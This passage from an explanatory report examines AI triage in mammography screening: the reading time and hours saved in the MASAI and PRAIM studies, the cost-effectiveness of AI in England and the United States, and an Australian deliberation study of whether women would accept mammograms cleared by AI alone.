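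| Every image a second time (meta-analysis) | 2,270 | 37 |
| Images the AI flagged after both readers cleared them (GEMINI) | 122 | 0.5 to 5 |

The figures come from different countries and AI systems, and they leave out the time spent on recalled women. But the differences are large enough to suggest that a programme short of radiologists would find more cancers by moving some of their time from the mammograms the AI most confidently rates as normal to those where its result differs from theirs.

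### Readings saved and hours saved

MASAI found a 44% reduction in readings but did not measure reading time. The saving in time may be smaller, because the readings that AI removes are mostly of normal-looking images, which radiologists read quickly.

In PRAIM, radiologists who used the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. If those times applied throughout the programme, not reading the 56.7% of examinations tagged as normal would save about 43% of the reading time. If radiologists then took 10% longer over each remaining examination, the saving would fall to 38%.

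These estimates assume that radiologists already see the AI's tags, which may speed up their reading. The researchers couldn't time readings without AI, so PRAIM can't show how much time AI saves compared with ordinary double reading.

Recalls also take up radiologists' time. Per 1,000 women, MASAI saved about 920 readings and led to 1.5 more recalls, while the Spanish strategy saved about 1,270 readings and led to 7 more recalls. At 39 seconds a reading, the savings are 10 hours in Sweden and 13.8 hours in Spain. If each recall took an hour of a radiologist's time, the net savings would be 8.5 hours in Sweden and 6.8 hours in Spain, so the Spanish strategy would save less work despite saving more readings. The net savings are equal when a recall takes about 40 minutes.

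The saved hours also help only if the programme can use them. At ten hours per 1,000 women, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would save about 1,000 hours, perhaps half to two thirds of one full-time job. That helps a unit with a vacancy it can't fill, but a fully staffed unit would benefit only if its radiologists had other work to do, such as seeing patients who are waiting for a diagnosis.

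### Does it save money?

The price of the AI could use up nearly all the money saved by replacing one of the two radiologists. *Cost-effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, which models costs in England, puts two human readers at £9.66 per woman and one reader with AI at £9.55. The AI accounts for £4.72 of the £9.55, almost as much as the £4.83 for the radiologist it replaces. Unlike the totals in the Singapore model described earlier, these figures leave out the cost of false alarms.

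At those prices, MASAI's workflow would save £4.44 per woman in readings but add £4.72 in AI costs, for a net cost of 28 pence. The Spanish strategy would save about £1.42 per woman, but its extra recalls would cancel this saving if each cost more than about £200. The financial case in England therefore depends mainly on the price of the AI and the value of finding more cancers. The calculation also assumes that programmes can hire enough radiologists at the going rate. Where they can't, an hour saved is worth more than an hour's pay.

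AI is harder to justify on cost when it doesn't replace anybody. ISPOR's *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* modeled adding AI to standard screening in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. It found that AI would prevent 0.13 breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women. Each additional year of life in full health would cost $303,279, which is more than health systems normally consider good value. AI would also find 21% more non-invasive cancers, which the model treats as a cost with no health benefit.

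### Would women accept an unread mammogram?

Even an accurate AI may not be allowed to clear images alone. In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025) asked 40 Australian women of screening age to compare four workflows. The women watched videos about screening and the evidence on AI, then discussed the options in small groups for 90 minutes.

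All of them rejected having AI read every mammogram without radiologists. They disagreed about the other three options, which were AI assisting two radiologists, AI replacing one radiologist, and triage in which AI alone clears the low-risk images.

Triage divided the women most. Supporters liked the idea of saving radiologists for the difficult images and thought the programme could set a strict threshold for the rest. Opponents wanted a person to decide on every mammogram, and evidence that triage was safe did not change their minds. Some women suggested a compromise in which radiologists check a sample of the images the AI clears.

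The women also differed on how accurate the AI would have to be. Some would accept AI that was as accurate as a radiologist, while others wanted 100% accuracy, which no radiologist achieves either. Popic and colleagues conclude that better accuracy alone is unlikely to persuade everyone to let AI make final decisions while clinicians are available. Many women accepted a shortage of radiologists as a reason to use AI, and they tended to prefer using it for triage or to replace one reader.

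Forty volunteers can't show what share of women hold each view. The discussions took place in 2022, before MASAI had reported any results, and the participants were younger and more often university-educated than Australian women of screening age. MASAI's results might reassure some of them about AI replacing a second reader, but they provide less evidence about leaving images unread by any human.

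Some participants worried that unfamiliarity with AI might discourage women from coming to screening. At PRAIM's rates, screening 100,000 women finds about 640 cancers, about 8 of them in images the AI tags as normal. If those images were left unread, screening would miss those 8 cancers, and it would miss about 8 more if the change led 1.2% of women to stay away. A programme that wants to leave these images unread could offer women a human reading on request, which would add little work if few asked for one.
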